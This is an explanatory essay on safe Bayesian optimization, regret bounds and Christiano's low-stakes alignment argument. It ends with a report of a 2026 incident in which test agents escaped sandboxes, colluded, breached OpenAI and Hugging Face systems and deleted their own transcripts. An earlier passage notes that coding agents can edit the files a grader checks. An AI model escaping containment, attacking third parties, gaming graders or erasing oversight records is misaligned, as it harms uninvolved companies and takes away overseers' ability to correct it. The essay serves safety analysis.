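Bayesian optimization has always had a version of this problem. A chemist searching for a drug can query a laboratory assay that measures how strongly each molecule binds to a protein, but the true objective is what the drug does in patients. The regret proof applies only to the assay. Molecules can score well for the wrong reason, for example by glowing in a test that uses light to detect binding. Chemists therefore confirm promising results with a different kind of test, then test a few candidates in animals and eventually in people. Each stage is closer to the true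 objective and costs more than the one before.

The contrast between Bayesian optimization and RLHF is partly a matter of degree. Both usually optimize a proxy for what people ultimately want, and in both the guarantee is only as good as the evaluation. But a search algorithm that proposes molecules has no access to the assay equipment, while a coding agent may be able to read the tests, guess how the grader works and edit the files the grader checks. The error in an assay stays roughly the same as the search algorithm improves, whereas a more capable agent can find errors in its grader that a weaker one would have missed.

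## What if one evaluation can do lasting harm?

A trial in patients is closer to the true objective than a laboratory assay, but a wrong guess in the trial can kill someone. A regret bound counts that death as one bad query among many, because it limits the total loss across queries, not the loss from any single one.

### What a low average allows

Suppose an optimizer chooses the settings for a chemical reactor every day for 1,000 days, and each day's output scores between 0 and 1. On 999 days it picks the best settings, which score 1. On the other day it picks settings that blow up the reactor, and the score is 0. Total regret is 1, so average regret is 0.001. A bound of √T, where T is the number of days, is about the best rate possible with noisy readings, and it would allow a total regret of about 31.6, enough for 31 explosions.

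This record makes sense only if the reactor is running again the next morning. If it exploded on day 100 and nobody could rebuild it, the remaining 900 days would also score 0, and the average loss would be about 0.9. The proof for GP-UCB rules this out by assuming that f is the same in every round, whatever the optimizer did before.

The proof also limits one round's regret to at most 2√β, provided the prior variance is at most 1 and the confidence band holds. An engineer could score an explosion at −1,000,000 to reflect its seriousness, but the bound would then grow about a million times larger too. An average regret of 1,000,000/√T falls below 0.1 only after 10¹⁴ days, or about 270 billion years.

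Finally, the loop depends on someone taking the next reading. If an explosion killed the engineers, the surrogate would stop being updated, however well the loop had worked until then.

### Searching only where it is safe

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) consider problems where even one very bad query is unacceptable. One example is choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, since a bad pattern can be painful. They point out that GP-UCB accepts low immediate rewards to explore. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, instead aims to keep the true value of every query above a threshold h.

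SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that people already know is safe. It also needs a smoothness bound L, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much f can change per unit of distance between settings. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies:

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound at x, and d is the distance between the two settings. Suppose the threshold is 10, the lower bound at 4 volts is 14, and f can change by at most 2 per volt. Then f is at least 10 within 2 volts of that setting, so every setting from 2 to 6 volts is safe to try. If readings at 6 volts then give a lower bound of 13, the safe set extends to 7.5 volts.

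SafeOpt considers only settings in the safe set that could be the best or could help enlarge the set, and it queries the one with the widest confidence band. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that applies GP-UCB's rule inside the safe set. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it didn't query low-scoring settings at the edge that would have let it expand the safe set to better ones.

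SafeOpt guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every query in the run is safe and that it eventually finds a setting within a chosen margin of the best one it can safely reach. That may not be the best setting overall. If 12 volts would work better than anything between 2 and 7.5, but the settings between 7.5 and 12 are painful, SafeOpt will never reach it.

Another version of SafeOpt also accepts a point if the point's own lower confidence bound clears the threshold. In the building example, with a band of 2.8 standard deviations, the lower bounds were 23.6 °C for the server room, 21.4 °C for the desk and 8.8 °C for the basement. If the threshold is 21 °C and the server room is the known safe start, this version tries the desk (truly 22 °C) but never the basement. It therefore avoids the coldest spot, which was GP-UCB's second choice, but like the pessimistic rule, it would never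 discover a boiler there.

Sui and colleagues also tested the algorithms on film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations cleared the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. Across the tests, SafeOpt made unsafe choices very rarely, while GP-UCB soon made one both with the films and with data on spinal stimulation in rats.

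### What SafeOpt has to know in advance

The proof assumes that the starting point is safe, that L is large enough, and that the confidence band contains f. The band depends on a known limit on f's norm, the measure of smoothness that also appears in the regret bounds for fixed functions. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical band with a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with each of three bands.

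| How they set the confidence band | Runs with at least one unsafe query |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| The proof's formula, with too small a norm | 1,338 |
| The proof's formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The formula allowed a 1% chance of failure, which would mean about 100 failed runs. The figures come from a single function, so they don't measure how often SafeOpt fails in general, but they show that a wrong assumption can remove the protection even when every query returns a real value.

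Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a limit on the norm from the kind of knowledge an engineer has. A very cautious guess makes the band so wide that the safe set may never grow. Trial and error isn't an option either, because the trials would have to be safe too. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on the norm.

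Their repair, LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety rule. If a reading y at x is never wrong by more than E, then x′ is safe whenever:

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L·d(x, x′). Both bounds are certain if L and E are right. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe point to query, but an error in the surrogate can no longer lead it to an unsafe one. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, although it did in the tests.

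Someone still has to know L, and estimating it by experiment would again require safe queries. Knowing L may be a reasonable requirement for a motor, since engineers know roughly how sharply its performance can change with a setting. The requirement is much harder to meet for a coding agent, because changing one character in a command can turn a harmless action into a destructive one.

Newer methods make similar assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the unknown system behaves. It assumes a prior model with a known limit on its error, and enough knowledge to certify at least one safe policy. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also starts from settings known to be safe. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for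 Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), it isn't always clear how to choose the quantities SafeOpt needs when the objective is truly unknown.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Such strict protection isn't always worthwhile. Fiedler and colleagues mention robots for which a crash is only a failed experiment, so accepting a few crashes allows bolder exploration and a better final policy. In 2021 Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 Atari experiments, proposed studying AI alignment under a similar condition.

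Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the system receives unfamiliar inputs, it may do badly for a while, but retraining on those inputs corrects it before the losses add up. He argues that developers then mainly need a good training objective, because they can train on the decisions that arise and don't have to anticipate every dangerous one.

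In his formal version, T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before the system has learned from a given one. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The table assumes that the constant multiplying ρk√T is 1 and that 10,000 decisions are worth 10,000 units in total.

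| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay before retraining (k) | Limit on total loss | Share of everything at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the limit allows the system to lose everything, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Christiano measures each decision by the value the world would have if the system made that decision and then acted perfectly ever after. Suppose perfect behaviour throughout would be worth 100, but the system's first decision is poor, and even perfect behaviour afterwards would now bring only 97. The best possible second decision is then also worth 97. If the system's second decision lowers the value to 96, the two decisions have lost 3 and 1, which add up to the total loss of 4. The losses add up this way for any number of decisions, because the intermediate values cancel.

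This sum includes lasting effects, unlike the regret in the GP-UCB proof. The world doesn't have to reset after each decision, but each decision's effect, including everything that follows from it, has to be small.

The final step uses a standard result from online learning. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points), ordinary gradient-based training on each decision keeps the total loss within a constant times √T of the best fixed model's loss. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano offers only an informal argument that something similar should hold if training can easily find an aligned model. He also acknowledges that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, partly because some effects take years to appear.

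The argument doesn't cover catastrophes. Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate the latter. His low-stakes condition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. He adds that harm is still possible when stakes are low, since a situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand.

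One later commenter thought existing techniques were good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved, though without a proof. That seems premature for tasks that people judge badly, because retraining on their approval can reinforce answers that are convincing but wrong.

### Does an online guarantee cover deployment?

In a separate forum exchange, a commenter suggested to Christiano that a good online guarantee should make a system immune to changes in its inputs, since the bound assumes nothing about them. Christiano replied that the guarantee covers average performance over a long sequence. A system that developers train for a while and then deploy could still do arbitrarily badly until they give it corrective data, which will generally be impossible after a catastrophic failure.

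The commenter then proposed letting a system make nearly all the mistakes that the bound allows before deployment, so that it couldn't make many more afterward. Christiano agreed with the logic but thought the plan extremely infeasible. Developers don't know the exact bound, and they would have to find every possible mistake during training.

Without that, the budget is a problem for them because, as the commenter pointed out, a system whose total regret is 1,000 below the bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding the bound. Christiano accepted this, and said that a developer who needed one good answer could ask 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training.

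He had in mind a task that is easy to repeat, testing whether another model is robust. If the testing model fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are bad, which is very different from the tested model causing a catastrophe 10% of the time. He hoped that good average performance in testing could therefore protect against the worst case. Whether it does depends on how the failures are distributed. If three independent tests each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if the tester never recognizes a particular kind of flaw, repeating the test won't reveal it.

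Last, the commenter worried that the remaining mistakes could appear after deployment, when human feedback may be far too slow for systems that think much faster than people. Christiano agreed that a system could need more training data then, as any machine learning system could. But he thought that if his wider approach worked at all, developers could more likely than not reduce the human role to small queries or remove it. Both accepted that the bound doesn't limit any particular later mistake, so they disagreed mostly about whether corrections could arrive in time.

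### Reading a plan and carrying it out

In ordinary RLHF, a query is fairly safe. If one of the answers a person compares is a plan for something terrible, the query mainly takes a few minutes of the person's time, and the reward model can learn from the judgement before anyone acts on the plan. The low-stakes assumption is therefore reasonable here, and regret is a sensible measure.

In Jenner's example, an agent's plan is catastrophic the first time it is carried out. The correction still comes in time if a person reads the plan first and recognizes the danger. But review has to be very reliable when the harm is large. If one plan in a thousand would be ruinous and reviewers catch 99% of those, about one ruinous plan gets through for every 100,000 plans reviewed.

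For many tasks, reading a plan isn't enough to judge it. It is often hard to tell whether a program works without running it, and an agent that operates a computer chooses each step after seeing the result of the one before. Developers therefore let agents act inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computer system meant to contain any damage and make carrying out a plan almost as safe as reading it.

### The Hugging Face incident

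In July 2026, sandboxes failed to contain a set of cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models working under reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to outside investigators' figures in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents communicated with each other despite measures to keep them apart, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

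Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. Staff then had to work around the clock, rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

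Even an accurate count of regret on the agents' tasks would have left out all of these harms, which fell mainly on a company that had no part in the test.

The correction also came late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. When agents act this quickly, it matters that k in Christiano's bound counts decisions rather than days.

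The account of the earlier warning signs rests largely on OpenAI's own report, because the independent evidence is limited. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

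Both companies kept enough control to investigate and repair their systems, so the failure was harmful but not irreversible. But the condition that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training looks less certain to hold after agents broke into a developer's research infrastructure. TechCentral.ie also reports that the agents found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, which are among the records people would need to correct the agents. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed its largest training runs while it strengthened its safeguards.
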